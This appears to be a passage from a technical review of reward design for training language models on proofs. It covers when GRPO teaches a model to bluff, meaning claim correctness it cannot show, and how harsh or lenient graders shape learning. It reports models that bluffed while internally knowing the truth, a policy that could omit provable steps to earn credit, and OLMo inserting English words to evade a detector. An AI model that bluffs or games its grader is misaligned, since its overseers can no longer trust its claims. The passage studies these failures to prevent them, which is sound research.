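GRPO compares bluffs and attempts within a group. With b = 0.6 and p = 0.77, attempts receive a higher average reward than bluffs only if r exceeds 0.78. If r is 0.97, attempts receive 0.75 on average, and in a group with four bluffs and four attempts, the average advantage is +0.07 for attempts and −0.07 for bluffs. If r is only 0.62, attempts receive 0.48 on average and bluffs have the positive advantage, +0.06. Bottman and Oblomkov subtract the group average but do not divide by the standard deviation, so these advantages are smaller than in ordinary GRPO.

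They tested the condition in three settings. Datalog, the first of these, is a simple language of facts and rules.

| Setting | Case at stake | Verdict that earns b unchecked | Attempt that can earn r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog | A statement that the rules cannot derive | "Derivable", without a valid proof | "Underivable", with a list of everything the rules can derive |
| Code | A buggy program | "Correct" | "Buggy", with an input that exposes the bug |
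| Grade-school word problems | Any problem | "I don't know" | A numerical answer |

The word problems follow Chow's original arrangement, so a model fails there by claiming ignorance of things it could work out.

Honesty here means the share of cases at stake on which the model gives the honest verdict or, for word problems, an answer. Bottman and Oblomkov count a run as collapsed if honesty ends at 20% or less and as surviving if it ends at 60% or more. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Below 1, the condition was somewhat too pessimistic. On the easier of two Datalog tasks, the runs at 0.80 collapsed, but all four at 0.95 survived. On code, runs collapsed at 0.95, survived at 2 and were still recovering at 1.25 when training stopped, so the experiments locate the threshold only loosely.

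For the word problems, a right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ. Adding λ to every reward puts this in the form above, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The model answered 70.1% of training problems correctly before training, so answering and saying "I don't know" break even at λ = 2.34. With a penalty four times the break-even value, the trained model said "I don't know" on at least 99% of test problems, including all those it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With a penalty 1.25 times the break-even value, it still answered 94% of test problems, because training had raised its accuracy enough to make answering worthwhile.

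### A checker compared with a lottery

That last result suggests that a policy can learn not to bluff even if the reward favors bluffing at first, provided its honest attempts improve. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the Datalog checker with a lottery that rewarded each honest verdict at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. Both rewards had the same average at the start, but better attempts raised the expected reward only under the checker.

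Nine matched pairs of runs had pr/b between 0.80 and 0.95. All nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with the checker, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. In the four runs at 0.95, the success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.86 or 0.87, which lifted pr/b above 1. Honesty fell at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race. While the ratio is below 1, each update makes honest attempts rarer, but the policy also learns from the remaining ones to succeed more often. Honesty recovers if the success rate rises fast enough, but if honest attempts disappear first, the policy has none left to learn from.

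The race is hard to win from much further below 1. On the harder Datalog task at 0.92, three runs with the checker fell to between 4% and 15% honest, then climbed to between 20% and 47% by the end. The matching lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less. Before these runs finished, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from a simulation fitted to other runs that each run with the checker had a 4–13% chance of surviving.

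The collapsed model still had the information it needed to answer honestly. Before the model was trained on the easier task, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to its internal activations to tell derivable statements from underivable ones. After collapse, the model called almost everything derivable, but the classifier's scores still separated the two kinds well. The researchers call the behavior bluffing for this reason.

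### Why honesty can fall before it rises

The baseline condition considers only buggy programs, but training also includes correct ones. On those, "correct" is the right verdict, and rewarding it makes the model more likely to give the same verdict on buggy programs. The fuller condition for an update to increase honesty includes this pull:

p̃r ÷ b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) ÷ (W_t × b)

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards the buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_t measures how undecided the model is about buggy programs, and W_o measures the same for correct programs. On correct programs, the right verdict earns c more than the wrong one. The coupling s measures how much an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on buggy programs.

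For one 3-billion-parameter coding model, s was 0.89 before training, W_o/W_t was 1.04 and c was equal to b, so κ was about 0.92. In terms of the ordinary success rate, honesty then rises from the first step only if pr/b exceeds about 2.1. As the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, W_o shrinks and the required pr/b falls back towards 1.

A run that starts between these two values should therefore get worse before it gets better. At pr/b = 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the coding model identified fell from 66% to 0% by step 30, then climbed back to 39% by step 100. The dip was much smaller on the easier Datalog task, where honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered. A developer who stopped the coding run after 30 steps would have wrongly concluded that the reward had failed.

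Removing the correct programs from training eliminated the dip, and the model identified 92% of buggy programs at step 10. But by step 30, it was also calling every correct program buggy.

### When honesty pays too much

The same coupling limits how high the reward for honest verdicts can be. If the reward for reporting bugs is too high, the updates on buggy programs also make the model more likely to report bugs in correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated from measurements before training that this would begin at a pr/b of about 2.15 to 2.2 for both of their coding models.

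They trained each model once below the ceiling and once above it. After training at a ratio of 2, the models accepted 79% and 78% of correct programs, about as many as before. After training at a ratio of 3, the models accepted only 45% and 52%, although they found about 90% of the bugs. A developer who measured only bug detection would have preferred the higher ratio.

On Datalog, the right verdict on derivable statements earned more than the bluff, which raised the estimated ceiling to about 4. No run reached that ceiling, and even the highest ratios lowered accuracy on derivable statements by only a point or two. No single ratio is therefore safe in every setting.

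### Starting generously, then cutting the reward

The race suggests a schedule that Bottman and Oblomkov call "generous, then cut". The developer first trains with a checker and a high reward for honest attempts, so that the success rate rises safely, then cuts that reward once the success rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1 after the cut. "Generous" refers to the size of the reward for a verified honest answer, not to accepting more flawed answers.

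On the easier Datalog task, the model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then for another 100 at 0.95. Both ratios are based on the original success rate of 0.77. That rate had risen to 0.87 by the time the ratio was cut, so the actual ratio was then 1.06. The model stayed 89–99% honest. Models trained at the lower reward from the start fell to lows of 6–48% honest, then recovered to 68–85%.

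The schedule made a larger difference on the harder task, where the generous phase lasted 200 steps and rewarded only valid proofs and valid lists, not unsupported verdicts. This phase raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77, so a reward that gave the original model a ratio of 0.92 gave the improved model 1.07. In three runs at that reward, the improved model stayed at least 67% honest and finished between 78% and 82% honest. With the same reward, the original model finished between 20% and 47% honest.

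The generous phase works less well without a real checker. In a run that used the lottery for the first 100 steps of the easier task, the success rate did not improve. After the switch to a reward with a real checker, honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. The run started its second phase with a ratio of 0.93, so waiting for the ratio to exceed 1 may be overly cautious.

These results come from models with at most 3.8 billion parameters and runs of at most 200 steps. Many settings had only one run, and each test of the schedule used a single model from the generous phase.

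### What carries over to proofs

For a policy with an unfinished proof, b is the average reward for presenting the proof as complete, r is the reward for admitting the gap if the grader confirms it, and p is the chance that the grader does so. If an accepted proof earns 1, then b equals f, the chance that the grader accepts this kind of flawed proof. If r is 0.3 and p is 0.8, admitting the gap earns 0.24 on average, so it beats bluffing only when f is below 0.24.

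Valid proofs are the counterpart of correct programs. The policy is right to claim that a valid proof is complete, so rewarding valid proofs could strengthen its habit of claiming completeness for every proof. This effect would be strongest while the policy is still unsure which of its proofs are valid. Rewarding admissions too heavily could instead lead the policy to report gaps in sound proofs.

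The analogy is weaker in several respects:

- **The payoff for bluffing can rise.** Bottman and Oblomkov kept b constant, but f can increase during training as accepted faults spread.
- **A proof grader is not an exact checker.** If it confirms invented gaps, p can rise without any improvement in honesty. In the worst case, its confirmations would be closer to a lottery than to a check.
- **An admission does not solve the problem.** In their bug-finding task, the honest verdict was also the right answer. With proofs, a policy could omit a step it was able to prove and collect the reward for admitting it, so an admission has to earn clearly less than a valid proof.
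- **Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation.** Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this would lower the threshold for one of their Datalog models from about pr/b = 1 to 0.77, but they did not train with it.

Problems that ask the solver to prove or disprove a statement are a closer match. If the statement is false, it may have a counterexample that a program can check, while a bogus proof succeeds only if a reader misses the error.

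### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards self-assessment

DeepSeekMath-V2 applies a reward of this kind to proofs. The policy writes a proof, followed by an analysis in which it gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If the response has the required format, its reward is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × agreement × quality of the analysis

The grader assigns the proof score. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between that score and the score the policy gives itself. The quality score comes from a separate judgment of whether the analysis is sound. According to Shao and colleagues, this scheme rewards faithfully acknowledging errors over falsely claiming to be correct.

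Whether admitting a gap scores higher than bluffing depends on the grader. Shao and colleagues do not work out the break-even point, but a simplified calculation from their formula gives one. Suppose the proof is flawed, the grader scores it 1 with probability f and 0 otherwise, and the analysis always counts as sound.

| Self-assessment | Reward if the grader accepts | Reward if the grader rejects | Average reward |
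|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the proof is valid | 1 | 0 | f |
| Admits the flaw | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.24 + 0.52f |

Admitting the flaw earns more than making a false claim only when f is below one half. At f = 0.2, admitting it earns 0.34, compared with 0.20 for the false claim. At f = 0.8, admitting it earns 0.66, compared with 0.80.

Changing the weight of 0.24 would not move the break-even point from f = 1/2. The two averages differ by 0.24 × (1 − 2f), so a larger weight would only strengthen the incentive on both sides of that point. The agreement term rewards the policy for predicting the grader's verdict, whether or not that verdict is right, so if a harsh grader rejects a certain kind of valid proof more than half the time, the policy gets more reward by calling those proofs flawed.

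At the false-acceptance rates that Kong and colleagues measured, admitting a gap would earn more than bluffing. At 48.4%, the rate for their original model, admission would earn 0.49 and a false claim 0.48. At 23.0%, the rate after training, admission would earn 0.36 and a false claim 0.23. But these rates are averages over many kinds of flaw. A policy that had found a bluff with an 80% chance of passing would still gain by claiming that the proof was valid.

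The break-even point also depends on the assumption that every analysis counts as sound. If only half of the honest admissions earned any credit in the separate judgment, the break-even point would fall from one half to one third. If every admission earned credit but half of the false claims about accepted proofs were rejected, it would rise to two thirds.

The reward also depends on where the policy admits the flaw. The table assumes that the policy admits it only in the analysis and that this does not affect the proof's score. If the policy states the gap in the proof itself and the grader always rejects such proofs, the reward is 0.24. This beats a false claim only when f is below 0.24, and it never beats writing a proof that looks complete and admitting the flaw in the analysis. The formula can therefore reward honest self-assessment without discouraging bluffs in the proof.

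The self-assessment term is small, but it can have a large effect on hard problems. Suppose the grader rejects all 16 proofs in a group, and four of the analyses admit the flaws. Those four responses get a reward of 0.24 and the other twelve get 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.73 for the four and −0.58 for the twelve, the same as if four proofs had passed and twelve had failed under a pass/fail reward. With the proof score alone, the policy would learn nothing from this group.

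### What the trained model did

Shao and colleagues report that, after this training, the policy's self-assessments usually distinguished its better proofs from its worse ones. They ran 32 attempts at each of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, letting the policy revise its work after each self-assessment. The proofs it scored highest were substantially better than its average proof. However, Shao and colleagues marked the proofs with their own grader, so this shows that the policy had learned to predict that grader's marks, not necessarily whether a proof was valid.

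Human experts marked the model's best proofs from three competitions. Shao and colleagues report that, on problems the model had not fully solved, it typically identified the genuine faults in its proofs. They do not say how often it missed a fault or claimed one that did not exist.

They also report no run without the self-assessment term, so its contribution is unclear. The prompt may have helped too. According to the prompt, the worst response is a wrong solution with a false claim that it is correct, and reporting unresolved problems is acceptable. The prompt includes a warning that cheating will be detected and penalized, but under the formula a false claim about a flawed proof can earn the full reward if both the proof and the analysis pass.

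## What does a harsh grader stop a model from learning?

A grader that rejects many valid proofs can leave the model without reward on hard problems, steer it away from valid but unusual methods, and penalize it for nonexistent faults. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, but arithmetic accuracy cannot be used to tell whether a model has stopped using a valid proof method.

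### Groups in which nothing passes

Under GRPO, a group in which every proof fails has no effect on the policy. Suppose that 2% of the policy's attempts at a problem are valid, that it makes 16 attempts, and that the grader never accepts a flawed proof. If the grader accepts 90% of valid proofs, each attempt has a 1.8% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the 16 passes is:

1 − (1 − 0.018)^16 ≈ 25%

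If the grader accepts only 40% of valid proofs, each attempt has a 0.8% chance of passing and only about 12% of groups are informative, meaning they contain both an accepted and a rejected proof. The table gives this share at other success rates.

| Success rate | Perfect grader | Accepts 90% of valid proofs | Accepts 40% of valid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 7% | 3% |
| 2% | 28% | 25% | 12% |
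| 10% | 81% | 78% | 48% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

A harsh grader mainly reduces what the model learns from hard problems. At a success rate of 2%, the harsher grader would need about 36 attempts per group instead of 16 to make a quarter of the groups informative, which more than doubles the writing and grading required. Still, a group in which no attempt passes teaches the model nothing false, which is better than reinforcing a bluff because it was the only attempt that passed.

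Some training methods discard the empty groups. Gupta and Joshi list DAPO, the GRPO variant that Egashira and colleagues used, as one of these methods. Discarding the groups saves computation but shifts training towards easier problems, and a harsh grader makes the shift larger. A problem with a 2% success rate supplies about a third as many usable groups as one with a 10% success rate when the grader accepts 90% of valid proofs, and a quarter as many when it accepts 40%.

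A harsh grader can also remove hard problems before training begins. Qu and colleagues estimated each problem's difficulty from 128 attempts by their starting model, graded by the same model that later supplied the rewards, and dropped any problem with no successful attempt. If the verdicts were pass or fail, a problem that the starting model solved in 2% of attempts would have a 10% chance of being dropped under the grader that accepts 90% of valid proofs, and a 36% chance under the one that accepts 40%. The model being trained would never train on a dropped problem, even after it had become able to solve it. Marks from 0 to 7 reduce this risk, because incomplete attempts can earn partial credit.

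These calculations assume that the grader is equally harsh on every problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of its problems but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. When the model's success rate is 2%, 15% of groups are informative at the first rejection rate and 27% at the second. A developer who tested such a grader on easy problems would greatly underestimate how many informative groups are lost on hard ones.

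### Correct answers that a checker rejected

The best evidence that false rejections harm real training runs comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studied final answers rather than proofs. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered a large collection of mathematics problems, and a widely used rule-based checker marked about 226,000 of its responses wrong. Two other language models rechecked those responses and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and found that all but one were correct.

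The figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The most common causes were words in an answer, formatting, and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

False rejections affected training most at the start. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 5,000 hard questions, with eight attempts per question, and used language models to recheck the rule-based checker's verdicts. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight attempts on 50% of the questions, but the recheck reduced this to 35%. So 30% of the questions that seemed to have no correct attempt had at least one. The gap narrowed later, although the checker kept rejecting correct answers.

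They then used TinyV, the small model that Cai and colleagues later adopted, to recheck every rejection during training and overturn those it judged wrong. This added about 6% overhead. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, in percent, after training with and without the rechecks.

| Test | Rule-based checker alone | With rejections rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 |
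| MATH | 72.40 | 73.40 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 |
| Olympiad | 31.65 | 32.40 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 |

Nearly all the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check with rules. On the other three tests, the differences were small and one was negative. Xu and colleagues had also chosen training questions on which the checker was known to reject correct answers, so the benefit on ordinary questions would probably be smaller. Cai and colleagues' results with TinyV were indeed less favorable.

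Avoiding questions that are hard to check did not solve the problem either. When Xu and colleagues trained the same model on 5,000 questions with simple answers, it scored only 53.01 on HardVerify-Math. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, but the result is a reason to avoid training only on problems that a grader handles easily.

Rechecking rejections is riskier for proofs than for answers. TinyV compares an answer with a known one, but a second proof grader has to judge the argument itself, and on hard problems nearly every proof it rereads is flawed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts are valid, and the first grader accepts 8 of those and no flawed proofs. A second grader rereads the other 992, wrongly accepting 5% of the flawed proofs and wrongly rejecting 10% of the valid ones. It recovers about 11 valid proofs but also accepts 49 flawed ones, so precision drops from 100% to 28%.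 The second grader would have to wrongly accept no more than about 1% of the flawed proofs to recover more valid proofs than it adds flawed ones.

### Methods that the marking scheme does not expect

A marking scheme usually follows a particular solution. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and the scheme gives 2 marks for checking the case n = 1 and 5 for an inductive step. A different proof uses the fact that the k-th odd number equals k² − (k − 1)², so everything in the sum cancels except n². This proof is complete but contains neither item in the scheme. A grader that deducts marks for every missing item would give it 0, while one that judges whether the argument works would give it 7.

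QED-Nano's strict prompt tells the grader to penalize omitted steps. MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics competitions, has a very similar prompt with the opposite rule. The version printed in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) requires the grader to follow the marking scheme, but also to credit other valid methods at the equivalent checkpoints and not to deduct marks merely because a listed step is missing. A grader can therefore follow a compulsory scheme and still accept other methods, provided it can recognize which steps are equivalent.

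A mark can also depend on which scheme the developer uses. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* reports that when o3 graded the same proofs with newly generated schemes, its average error rose from just under one mark to 1.16 with schemes by Gemini and 1.20 with schemes by o3 itself. The experts had marked the proofs using the original schemes, so some of this rise may only mean that the new schemes divided the marks differently.

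Common tests of graders can miss a bias against unfamiliar methods. Ospanov and colleagues made their test proofs by planting errors in reference solutions, so the correct parts follow the expected method. For a larger synthetic set, they let a model closely paraphrase the reference for proofs meant to earn full marks. A grader that treated every departure from the reference as an error could do well on such proofs. Fine-tuning on the synthetic set improved agreement with experts, but it gave the grader few chances to learn that an unexpected method can be valid.

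Removing the marking scheme is not an easy solution. Shao and colleagues specially trained a grader to apply the same general standards to every problem without a reference solution, so it has no particular method to favor. But the six graders tested on ProofBench all gave scores that were too high when they had neither a marking scheme nor a reference solution.

### Why accuracy can recover when variety does not

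When a grader systematically rejects certain valid proofs, a policy can recover by no longer writing them. Suppose that half of a policy's valid proofs use a standard method and half use an unusual one. The grader accepts 90% of the standard proofs, 30% of the unusual ones and no flawed proofs. In the simple model of selection used earlier for bluffs, the ratio of standard to unusual proofs triples every round, and after five rounds only 0.4% of the proofs use the unusual method.

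Every proof the policy writes is then valid, so its accuracy looks perfect. The grader's false-rejection rate has also fallen from 40% to about 10%, although the grader has not changed. The loss shows only on a problem that the standard method cannot solve.

Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in a domain, training on that domain can do no better than plateau. A proof grader would have the same effect on a problem if every valid proof the policy could find used a method the grader always rejects.

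The policy may also learn to avoid rejection without changing its method. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected correct answers in English, OLMo learned to evade the language detector by inserting repeated English words.

### Rare proofs under an exact checker

A model can lose variety in its proofs even when the grader is not too harsh. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found that GRPO neglects rare correct proofs even when Lean checks them exactly. They trained a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on 200 others. Training made the model more likely to prove a theorem within 1 to 16 attempts. With many more attempts, up to 512, it did worse than the original model.

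If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Raising p from 50% to 60% is a large gain for a single attempt but makes no practical difference over 512 attempts, because success was already almost certain. The same proportional increase from 1 in 512 barely affects a single attempt, but it raises the chance of at least one success over 512 attempts from 63% to 70%. Improvement at large N therefore depends on making rare correct proofs more likely.

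GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs. He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by how probable they were before training, then checked which ones had become more probable. The higher a proof ranked, the more often its probability had risen. Nothing in GRPO's objective favors common proofs, so He and colleagues suspect that the cause is the optimizer, the procedure that turns the objective into changes to the model.

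One remedy, the unlikeliness reward, gives a correct proof less reward the more likely the model was to generate it. The reward ranges from about 0.75 for the most probable attempt in a group to about 1 for the least probable. Incorrect proofs still receive no reward.

Without any training, the starting model proved 7,707 theorems in one pass through the training set. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 7,860, and the unlikeliness reward, combined with two updates per batch and a stronger penalty for straying from the starting model, raised it to 8,065. The number of distinct proofs fell throughout the ordinary run, but with this combination it recovered after an initial drop. The model did slightly worse when it had only one or two attempts.

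The unlikeliness reward would be risky with a language-model grader, because it would also favor rare bluffs that the grader accepts. It also cannot help a valid proof that the grader rejects, since that proof gets no reward however rare it is.

*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) gives another example of a model that tries a narrow range of proofs after training with an exact checker. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL proved 38 theorems on a standard test with 16 attempts at each, 42 with 32 attempts and still 42 with 64. It found further proofs when prompts suggested different proof structures. This means the model could use approaches that it rarely chose by itself, so some of the lost variety may be recoverable without retraining.

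No published 2026 study appears to measure how training against a language-model grader changes the variety of proofs. Such a study would have to distinguish a proof's method from its wording. According to *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), several studies have found that reinforcement learning makes outputs more alike, and researchers have tried to prevent this with rewards based on likelihood, shared words or distance between numerical representations of the text. But two proofs could differ greatly by any of those measures and still use the same method.

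The closest evidence is the human evaluator's comment that QED-Nano tends strongly to use computation in geometry. Qu and colleagues suggest that current reinforcement learning favors this style over looking for a structural insight. But QED-Nano was trained on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 before its reinforcement learning began, so the tendency could have come from those proofs.

### Faults that do not exist

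When a grader invents a fault in a valid proof, it lowers the proof's mark just as it would for a real fault. A model that writes out every routine step to avoid such penalties may produce clearer proofs, but it also uses more tokens. Shao and colleagues found that models often could not finish a rigorous proof of a hard olympiad problem within 128,000 tokens.

Graders can also penalize real mistakes that no longer matter, as ProofGrader did when a valid proof followed an abandoned attempt. A policy trained on these grades might learn to leave abandoned work out of its final proof, which would be an improvement. But it might also learn to persist with failing approaches, and so solve fewer problems.

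Training can encourage a grader to invent faults. Shao and colleagues first rewarded their grader for matching the experts' scores, without checking the faults it reported, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and describing a fault that wasn't there. Inventing faults in valid proofs would lower its total reward, but only slightly if valid proofs were rare. If 80% of the training proofs deserved 0, a grader that gave every proof 0 would earn at least 80% of the available reward.

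Shao and colleagues addressed this with meta-verification, a second check that assesses the grader's report. Experts rated a sample of reports at 0, 0.5 or 1 according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. The researchers trained a model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, then included its rating in the grader's reward:

reward = format × closeness to the experts' score × quality of the report

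The format term is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, a correct score supported only by an invented fault gets zero reward if the meta-verifier rates the report 0.

The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, while the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. Part of the rise may come from reports that suit the meta-verifier without being more truthful. The proof's reward depends on the grader's score, so better explanations for equally accurate scores would not necessarily improve the policy's training.

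More truthful reports help when a developer uses the reports themselves, such as to revise a proof or label new training data. In Shao and colleagues' automatic labeling, a reported fault counts only if most of several meta-verification checks confirm it. A proof gets a low label only if enough of the analyses that gave it its lowest score are confirmed this way. If the evidence is inconclusive, they discard the proof or send it to an expert.

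This protection becomes more important as the number of analyses grows. Suppose a proof passes only if eight analyses report no faults, and each analysis has a 20% chance of reporting a fault in a valid proof. If the analyses were independent, only 17% of valid proofs would pass. If a second check dismissed nine out of ten of these false reports, 85% would pass.

The difference would be smaller in practice, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes across separate analyses. When Kong and colleagues required eight checks to agree, their grader's false-rejection rate rose by only two percentage points. A second check can also dismiss real faults, which would make the grader more lenient.

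### Rigor demanded of final answers

Qu and colleagues found that asking for more rigor can make a model's answers worse. They tested a refinement procedure from DeepSeekMath-V2 on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems with checkable final answers. The model writes several solutions, reviews each one several times, and uses the criticisms to rewrite the solutions it rated highest. It repeats this for several rounds, with prompts that demand rigorous proofs. QED-Nano's score fell from 66.3% to 58.3%, but gpt-oss-20b's rose from 61.5% to 69.8%.

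Qu and colleagues explain that a solution can reach the right answer while skipping details or making reasonable simplifying assumptions. The procedure rejects such solutions and replaces them with ones that look more rigorous but can be less accurate. This would account for QED-Nano's loss but not gpt-oss-20b's gain. Each model reviewed and rewrote its own work, so the difference could come from skill at either reviewing or rewriting. On problems that ask for proofs, where omitted details matter more, the same procedure raised QED-Nano's score on IMO-ProofBench from 40% to 54%.

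All of this happened at test time, when the models were no longer learning, so it is not evidence of how harsh rewards affect training. A similar substitution could happen during training if a grader rejected a terse but valid proof and accepted a longer, flawed one. GRPO would then make the model more likely to write the flawed proof and less likely to write the valid one.

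## Where should the threshold be set, and should it move during training?

A lenient threshold can teach the policy to bluff, while a harsh one can leave it without reward on hard problems. For a single verdict, a simple rule balances the two risks. Suppose a false acceptance costs C_A, a false rejection costs C_R and a correct verdict costs nothing. If a proof has probability q of being valid, accepting it costs (1 − q) × C_A on average and rejecting it costs q × C_R. Accepting is therefore cheaper when:

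q > C_A ÷ (C_A + C_R)

If accepting an invalid proof does as much harm as rejecting a valid one, the grader should accept any proof that is more likely to be valid than not. If accepting an invalid proof does four times as much harm, the grader should accept a proof only when its chance of being valid is above 80%.

The rule works only if the grader's score is a probability, and often it isn't. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether Lean would accept a formal proof, giving each proof a score between 0 and 1. The model's verdicts were right for 75.2% of 68,932 proofs with a cutoff of 0.5, and for 83.1% with a cutoff of 0.86, which the researchers had chosen on other proofs. Accuracy counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally, so 0.5 would have been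 the best cutoff if the scores had been true probabilities.

The probability that a proof with a given mark is valid depends, like precision, on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a grader is nine times as likely to give a certain mark to a valid proof as to a flawed one. A proof with that mark has a 90% chance of being valid if half of the policy's attempts are valid, but only a 32% chance if 5% are. If accepting a flawed proof is as harmful as rejecting a valid one, the grader should accept the proof in the first case and reject it in the second.

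### Why training has no fixed costs

In GRPO, the effect of a grading error depends on the other attempts in the group. With pass/fail rewards and 16 attempts, an accepted proof gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only one accepted, +1 if eight pass and +0.26 if fifteen pass. A rejected proof gets −0.26, −1 and −3.87 in the same three groups. A false acceptance therefore has the most influence when nearly all the other attempts fail, and a false rejection when nearly all the others pass, so no fixed pair of weights for the two errors fits both cases.

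The harm from a grading error also depends on what the policy does next. Accepting a flawed proof is worse if later proofs with the same flaw also pass, and rejecting a correct one is worse if the policy rarely finds the method it uses.

Experiments haven't established how much each kind of grading error harms training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues say that they do not establish which errors cause which training outcomes. Gupta and Joshi list the choice of target as an open disagreement, with some researchers advising developers to put precision first and others to maximize J.

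### Two graders compared

Suppose grader A accepts 90% of valid proofs and 10% of flawed ones, while grader B accepts 60% and 2%. They could also be the same grader with a lower and a higher threshold. Grader B's error rates are realistic for some reward models. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted 2.0% of incorrect responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, although researchers had created the incorrect responses artificially.

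Suppose the policy makes 1,000 attempts at problems on which its success rate is 5%, so 50 of the proofs are valid.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 45 | 30 |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 95 | 19 |
| Precision | 32% | 61% |
| J | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Grader A has the higher J, but grader B has the higher precision. If rewarding a flawed proof is as bad as failing to reward a correct one, a developer should not reward the proofs that A accepts, because two thirds of them are flawed.

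That conclusion doesn't directly apply to GRPO, which compares accepted proofs with rejected ones. Only 0.6% of the proofs that A rejects are valid, so an accepted proof is still far more likely to be valid than a rejected one. If the errors are random, training on A's verdicts moves the policy in the right direction.

### How strongly each grader favors valid proofs

The size of this effect follows from the formula for the advantage. If the grader accepts k of n attempts, the average reward is k ÷ n and the standard deviation is √(k(n − k)) ÷ n. Each accepted attempt has an advantage of √((n − k) ÷ k), and each rejected attempt has one of −√(k ÷ (n − k)).

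Adding up the advantages of the accepted attempts gives √(k(n − k)), and the rejected attempts add up to the same amount with a minus sign. Some of each total goes to valid proofs. If the share of valid proofs is v₁ among accepted attempts and v₀ among rejected ones, the expected net amount that goes to valid proofs, per attempt, is:

push = average of [√(k(n − k)) ÷ n] × (v₁ − v₀)

The first factor is the average spread of the rewards in a group. The spread is zero when every attempt in the group passes or every attempt fails. The second factor measures how much better the accepted proofs are than the rejected ones. Grader A does better on the first factor and grader B on the second.

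With 16 attempts and a 5% success rate, 91% of A's groups contain both an accepted and a rejected proof, compared with 55% of B's. The average spread is 0.314 for A and 0.153 for B. The gap in validity is 0.316 for A and 0.591 for B. Multiplying the average spread by the gap gives 0.099 for A and 0.090 for B, so A, the more lenient grader, is slightly ahead.

The table shows how this changes with the success rate and group size. Its values are calculations from the assumed error rates, not experimental results.

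| Success rate | A, 16 attempts | B, 16 attempts | A, very large groups | B, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.065 |
| 5% | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.128 |
| 50% | 0.387 | 0.301 | 0.400 | 0.314 |

On hard problems, the better grader depends on the number of attempts. Large groups of attempts almost always contain an accepted proof, so B loses little by being strict and gains from its higher precision. At a 5% success rate, B is already ahead with 32 attempts, 0.109 to 0.105. With very large groups, A is better once the success rate passes about 13%.

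Whether GRPO divides by the standard deviation helps explain the conflicting advice about precision and J. Some versions subtract the group average but skip the division. With p as the success rate, the push is J × p(1 − p) × (n − 1) ÷ n, so the grader with the higher J always gives the stronger push, whatever its precision. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups in which few proofs pass, where precision matters more.

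The calculation describes only the average update and assumes random errors, so it treats the 95 flawed proofs that A accepts as unrelated. If most of them share a persuasive flaw, the policy can learn that flaw, and A's small lead with 16 attempts would be a poor reason to choose A. The lead of 0.009 on hard problems also comes from rewarding 15 more valid proofs than B does, along with 76 more flawed ones.

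### Partial credit instead of a threshold

A developer can use both thresholds. If A and B are the same grader at different thresholds, a proof can earn 1 for passing both, 0.5 for passing only the lower one, and 0 for failing both. The table gives the push for very large groups under the same assumptions.

| Rule | 5% success rate | 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold (A) | 0.110 | 0.400 |
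| Higher threshold (B) | 0.128 | 0.314 |
| Half credit between the two | 0.131 | 0.392 |

Half credit slightly beats both thresholds on the harder problems and comes close to the better threshold on the easier ones. It also doesn't require the developer to know the success rate beforehand.

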